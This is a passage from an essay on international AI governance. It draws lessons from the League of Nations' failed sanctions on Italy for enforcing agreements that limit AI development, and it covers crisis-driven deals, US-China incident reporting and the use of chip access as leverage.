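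Leicht expects agreements on AI to be harder because governments disagree about how important AI is. When the United States divided the world into three tiers for access to its best chips, he saw little of the frantic bargaining he would have expected from governments that knew what was at stake. Their priorities would also change during long negotiations. The European Union's AI Act began as technical regulation of a minor issue, then nearly failed when AI became politically important. He therefore expects narrow, hurried deals after something has gone wrong, and wants experts to have short, workable proposals ready.

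Events in 2026 partly support him. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents, the kind of narrow measure he expected, and neither has accepted a limit on development. But they began talking about superintelligence much sooner than readers of his essay would have expected. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like *Plan A* at only 5 to 20 per cent.

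Waiting for a crisis also works only if the crisis leaves time to act. Governments can move quickly when they have to, as they did in agreeing on the first sanctions against Italy. A warning about AI might come early enough, perhaps from a frightening but limited accident, or it might come after someone had trained the system an agreement was meant to prevent.

### The lessons that survive

Some lessons from the League depend on the fact that conquest was visible and reversible, and these do not carry over well. Others still hold, and a few become more important:

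- **Agree on the response before the breach.** League members were still studying an oil embargo four months into the war. Governments facing an AI project might not have four months.
- **Do not count on a quick verdict.** The League condemned Italy in four days without stopping it. Finding a secret data centre would be harder than finding the Italian army, but it would still be only the beginning.
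- **Include what the violator needs most.** For Italy this was probably the Suez Canal, and for an AI project it would be chips, including those already delivered.
- **Do not announce a measure and then wait.** Italy used the delay over oil to build up its stocks. An AI developer could use a similar delay to finish training.
- **Expect enforcers to protect their other interests.** Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany. The United States and China want trade, a lead in AI and no nuclear war, so only a very strong belief in a shared danger is likely to outweigh all three.
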